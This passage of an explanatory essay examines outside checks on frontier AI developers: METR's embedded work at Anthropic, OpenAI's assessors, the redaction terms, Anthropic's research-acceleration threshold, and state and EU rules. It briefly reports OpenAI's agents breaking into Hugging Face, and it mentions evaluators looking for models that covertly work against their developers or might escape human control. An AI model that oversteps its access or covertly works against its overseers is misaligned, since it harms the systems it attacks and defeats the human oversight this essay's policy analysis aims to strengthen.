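A health ministry learns more about performance from WHO's decision than a passenger learns from a vehicle approval, partly because the TB software is much easier to assess. It performs one narrow task, a laboratory can establish the right answer for each X-ray, and FIND can run a new product on the same images without putting a patient at risk. There is no equivalent set of journeys for testing driverless vehicles, because what happens next on a road depends on what the car does. However, the vehicle rules require continued monitoring by the manufacturer, while WHO's 2025 finding is a judgement about products at one point in time.

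The invented assistant's operating conditions are as hard to list as a driverless car's, because people can ask it about anything. But a judge can mark each of its answers, and an outside laboratory could put thousands of hidden questions to it cheaply and without endangering anyone, as FIND does with X-rays for tuberculosis software. The difficulty of listing the operating conditions is therefore a poor excuse for the developer to keep all the testing in-house. If a laboratory put 2,995 fresh questions to the assistant and found no violations, the result could support the 0.1% limit for the kinds of question sampled. The company would still need something like the monitoring in the vehicle rules to cover questions that nobody had thought to ask.

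## Outside checks on frontier AI developers

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outsiders work inside the company and check its safety, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had followed with a similar promise. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge of "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

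Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation. They can examine what the company shows them and publish their conclusions on agreed terms, but the company still sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when it crosses one. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for the state and can order a bank to change what it does.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. It also works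 with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI named four outside assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR studies misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far.
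- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reviews the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms differ a good deal, as three of the arrangements show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
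|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No fixed end announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
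| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator say that the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit on disclosing findings about internal models may matter more than any redaction, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one such model. If they find a serious problem, they can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but they can't tell the public. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish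 what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but makes less sense for a finding that a threshold is too lax or a test too small. Nobody can use such a finding to attack the system, and a delay could leave customers relying on the faulty claim.

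Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

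Open access lets an evaluator find problems that nobody thought to ask about. If the company behind the invented assistant shared only the 1,000 answers, an evaluator could recalculate the upper bound and point out that the prompts were repeated. An evaluator who could also read the staff's messages might discover that the company had abandoned two earlier tests after seeing violations.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

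METR has checked one of Anthropic's thresholds in detail. The threshold, part of Anthropic's safety policy, covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers, and in the extreme case, AI systems would build their own successors with little human involvement. The threshold is measured by a ratio, the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate, rather than by a count of violations.

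METR had reviewed Anthropic's case on this subject once before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

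The next report, in August, stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" could lead a reader to think the speed-up was well below two.

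In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and had held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as the baseline, and most of the figures come from the company's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

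| Estimate | Present rate, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Suppose the threshold is a factor of exactly two. To show that it is under the threshold, a developer needs an upper bound below two, just as the assistant's company needs one below 0.1%. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so these data neither support "not yet by a factor of 2" nor prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The conclusion depends on whether the developer has to show that it is below the threshold or someone else has to show that it is above. For a threshold meant as an early warning, it is reasonable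 to require the developer to show that it is still below.

Whether a model has crossed the threshold also depends on exactly what the threshold measures, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about it even if they agreed on every measurement. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If only AI's share counts, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.7.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected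 from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Under the policy, an expectation is enough to meet the threshold, so it is met whether or not Anthropic's models had observably crossed it. The distinction matters more for judging the August report, which was wrong at publication if the models had observably crossed the threshold by July. If Anthropic met the threshold only in November, because of what it then expected, the report had only gone out of date. Anthropic's statement is compatible with the second account, and METR's review does not rule out the first.

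The outside check gave the public an independent estimate with a range and showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. It may also have hastened Anthropic's announcement five days later, but Anthropic had all of METR's data and was watching its own models improve, so the timing doesn't prove this. METR couldn't set the threshold, declare it crossed on the company's behalf or order any new safeguard.

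Outsiders can't check METR's work in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it explained that the material could help rival developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could freely publish its conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

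Redaction had mattered much less a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. That report assessed the risk of AI agents acting in unintended ways inside the companies. Evidence about the speed of research is far more useful to competitors, so a threshold based on it will be especially hard to check in public.

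### What governments require

Governments have begun to require outside checks of their own, but most of these checks test whether a developer followed its own rules.

| Rule | Who checks | Does the checker judge the threshold itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes. It can challenge the developer's criteria, although it does not write them |
| California's SB 53 | State authorities | No. They check that the developer has published a framework and kept to it |
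| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | State authorities | No, for the same reason |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Probably not |
| White House Accord, with auditors by 31 December 2026 | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | Nothing in the commitments so far requires it |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define and justify their criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. OpenAI explained how its practices fit the Code shortly before those powers took effect (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety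 practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

A company with a limit like the assistant's would therefore have to justify the 0.1% figure to the AI Office. The Office could ask why 1,000 injuries a year are acceptable. But it has no official number to compare the answer with, so much depends on how far its staff are willing to question the company's reasoning.

California's law, SB 53, leaves the criteria to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation,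 according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Suppose such a law covered the assistant's company, and its framework stated, "We release a model if it gives 1,000 test answers without a violation." The company did this, so it complied. The upper bound of 0.30% doesn't put it in breach, because the framework didn't specify a confidence level. A rival that promised an upper bound below 0.1% but achieved 0.12% would be in breach, even though its evidence was much better. Laws of this kind can therefore reward developers for promising little, unless the state also helps decide what the framework must contain.

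Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor is harder to ignore than a published document, and may notice that a company has skipped a test. But since Illinois follows the Californian model, auditors will probably still assess each developer against its own framework. A clean audit would then show that the company had kept its commitments, even if those commitments were weak.

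The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But a six-week review of alignment tests differs from an audit of a company's internal controls.

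### Independence, competence and secrecy

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

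METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the November assessment. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. These rules cover money but not friendship or an evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR's record is a better defence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in one review, and Anthropic still widened METR's access afterwards. In another, it said the company's public wording was less informative than it could have been. Gyges is right about authority, though, and METR's integrity wouldn't change that.

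Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that their former colleagues have become afraid to work with outsiders as they used to. Whoever is right about the dismissals, written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and the employees.

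Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that auditors don't yet have much to audit. Cotra writes that companies don't make structured claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply accounting standards, AI evaluators often have to invent a test and then interpret the results. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

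This objection is strong against treating an evaluator's verdict on catastrophic risk as settled, but weaker against more modest checks. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" without needing a theory of AI takeover. An auditor can likewise establish how many independent tests a company ran, whether it reported all of them and how many planted violations its judge caught. Mistakes of this kind are common enough in published safety claims that auditors have plenty of useful work to do while the harder science develops.

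Secrecy makes the other two problems worse, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's independence and skill. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators deep access lets it be accountable without publishing that information. Cotra replies that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Anthropic's argument justifies keeping a working attack secret, but Cotra's applies to the size of a test and the number of violations, which seldom help an attacker. Evidence that can't be published could go unredacted to somebody outside the company who has the power to act on it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version of METR's report.

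### Proposals for stronger checks

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed standardising the work of outside assessors. Constantin reports that the company set out four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. Common rules would make it easier to compare assessments of different developers. But a developer that writes the rules for its own assessors also influences which questions they ask, so such principles would be more credible if evaluators and governments had an equal part in writing them. Evaluators have started writing standards themselves, and Transluce will use one of these, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

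Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes three layers of checks: tests by the developer, assessments by qualified third parties, and government tests for the gravest risks. Government testing before release would be mandatory for the most advanced models. Governments would also set standards for safety and robustness, and could restrict dangerous capabilities, including AI that carries out AI research on its own.

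Of these proposals, Microsoft's goes furthest towards letting a public body judge the threshold itself. It would also make secrecy less of a problem, since government testers could combine a developer's confidential data with classified knowledge about attackers. The main obstacle is governments' lack of expertise. Microsoft suggests that they build on emerging industry practices and involve industry experts from the start, but make the final decisions themselves. This could repeat the problem with standards committees, where the companies under scrutiny supply much of the knowledge. Mandatory tests could also delay useful products if the government had too few testers.

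The Carnegie report focuses more on making existing laws work. It treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and an adviser works at OpenAI. Another member works at Transluce, which would gain from more demand for evaluation. The report discloses these affiliations, which also illustrate that developers, evaluators and governments all recruit from a small pool of experts.

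The Carnegie report leaves California to decide, among other things, how detailed a developer's framework has to be. This matters a great deal when an auditor can judge only whether the developer followed its framework. If the state required each developer to promise in its framework that the upper bound would be below its limit at 95% confidence, an auditor could no longer pass the assistant's company on 1,000 clean answers.
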